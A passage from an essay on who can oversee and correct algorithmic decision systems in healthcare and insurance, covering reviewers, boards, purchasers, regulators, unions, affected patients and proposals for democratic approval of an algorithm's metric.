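Reviewers also can't correct cases they never see. A hospital might have 100 places for extra care and use a system that fills them from a list of 1,000 patients by predicted cost. If the system chooses only 60 of the 100 sickest patients, a doctor who reviews its choices can reject the 40 less sick patients it chose but won't find the 40 sicker ones it left out. When Obermeyer's team found a failure of this kind, the remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted, which required the manufacturer's help.

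Discrimination may also be invisible in a single file. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the system or redesign the work around it. They also include compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. These overseers can see more than a nurse can, but an insurer's own analysts may still not question its goal.

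The insurer's board has the most direct power over the system's goal. It could judge the system by hospital readmissions and patients' ability to walk, as well as by days of care. Those outcomes take longer to measure, and the insurer might have to pay for more care, so a board focused on short-term costs has a reason to keep the current metric.

Purchasers have the most influence before they sign a contract. An opinion article in FedScoop argues that governance of government AI starts with choices such as procurement, long before anyone uses the system to make a decision. A public agency could ask what the system predicts and how the vendor set the cut-off, insist on the right to withhold the system's advice in randomly chosen cases as an audit, and refuse any contract that pays the vendor per denial. A small clinic buying standard software has much less bargaining power.

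Regulators can impose limits that companies would not choose themselves. The RealPage settlement, for example, limited rules that kept recommended rents high. Regulators can also demand data that a company would prefer to keep private. But they often learn about a harmful metric only after people have complained or sued.

**Unions** can challenge targets without leaving an individual nurse exposed. The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that call-mood scores could affect the variable part of workers' pay by up to 40%, yet employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the AI. Unions also represent workers, whose interests can differ from those of patients or tenants.

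People affected by a decision need to know that a system was involved before they can question it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that under the AI Act, deployers will have to tell people when listed high-risk systems are used in decisions about them. Ji points out that ways of challenging a decision usually take its target as given. A patient can argue for six more days of rehabilitation, but an appeal form has no place to argue that the insurer should measure recovery instead of days. Patients' groups could make that case to the insurer's board or a regulator, using appeal results from many patients as evidence.

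Green proposes that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. A strict spending limit approved this way would be legitimate even if some patients lost care they wanted.

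Private insurers have no voters who could approve the metric, so the nearest equivalent would be to require a regulator's approval before they use it. The regulator's review would delay good systems as well as bad ones, so it would be easiest to justify for decisions that can cause serious harm, such as ending a patient's care.
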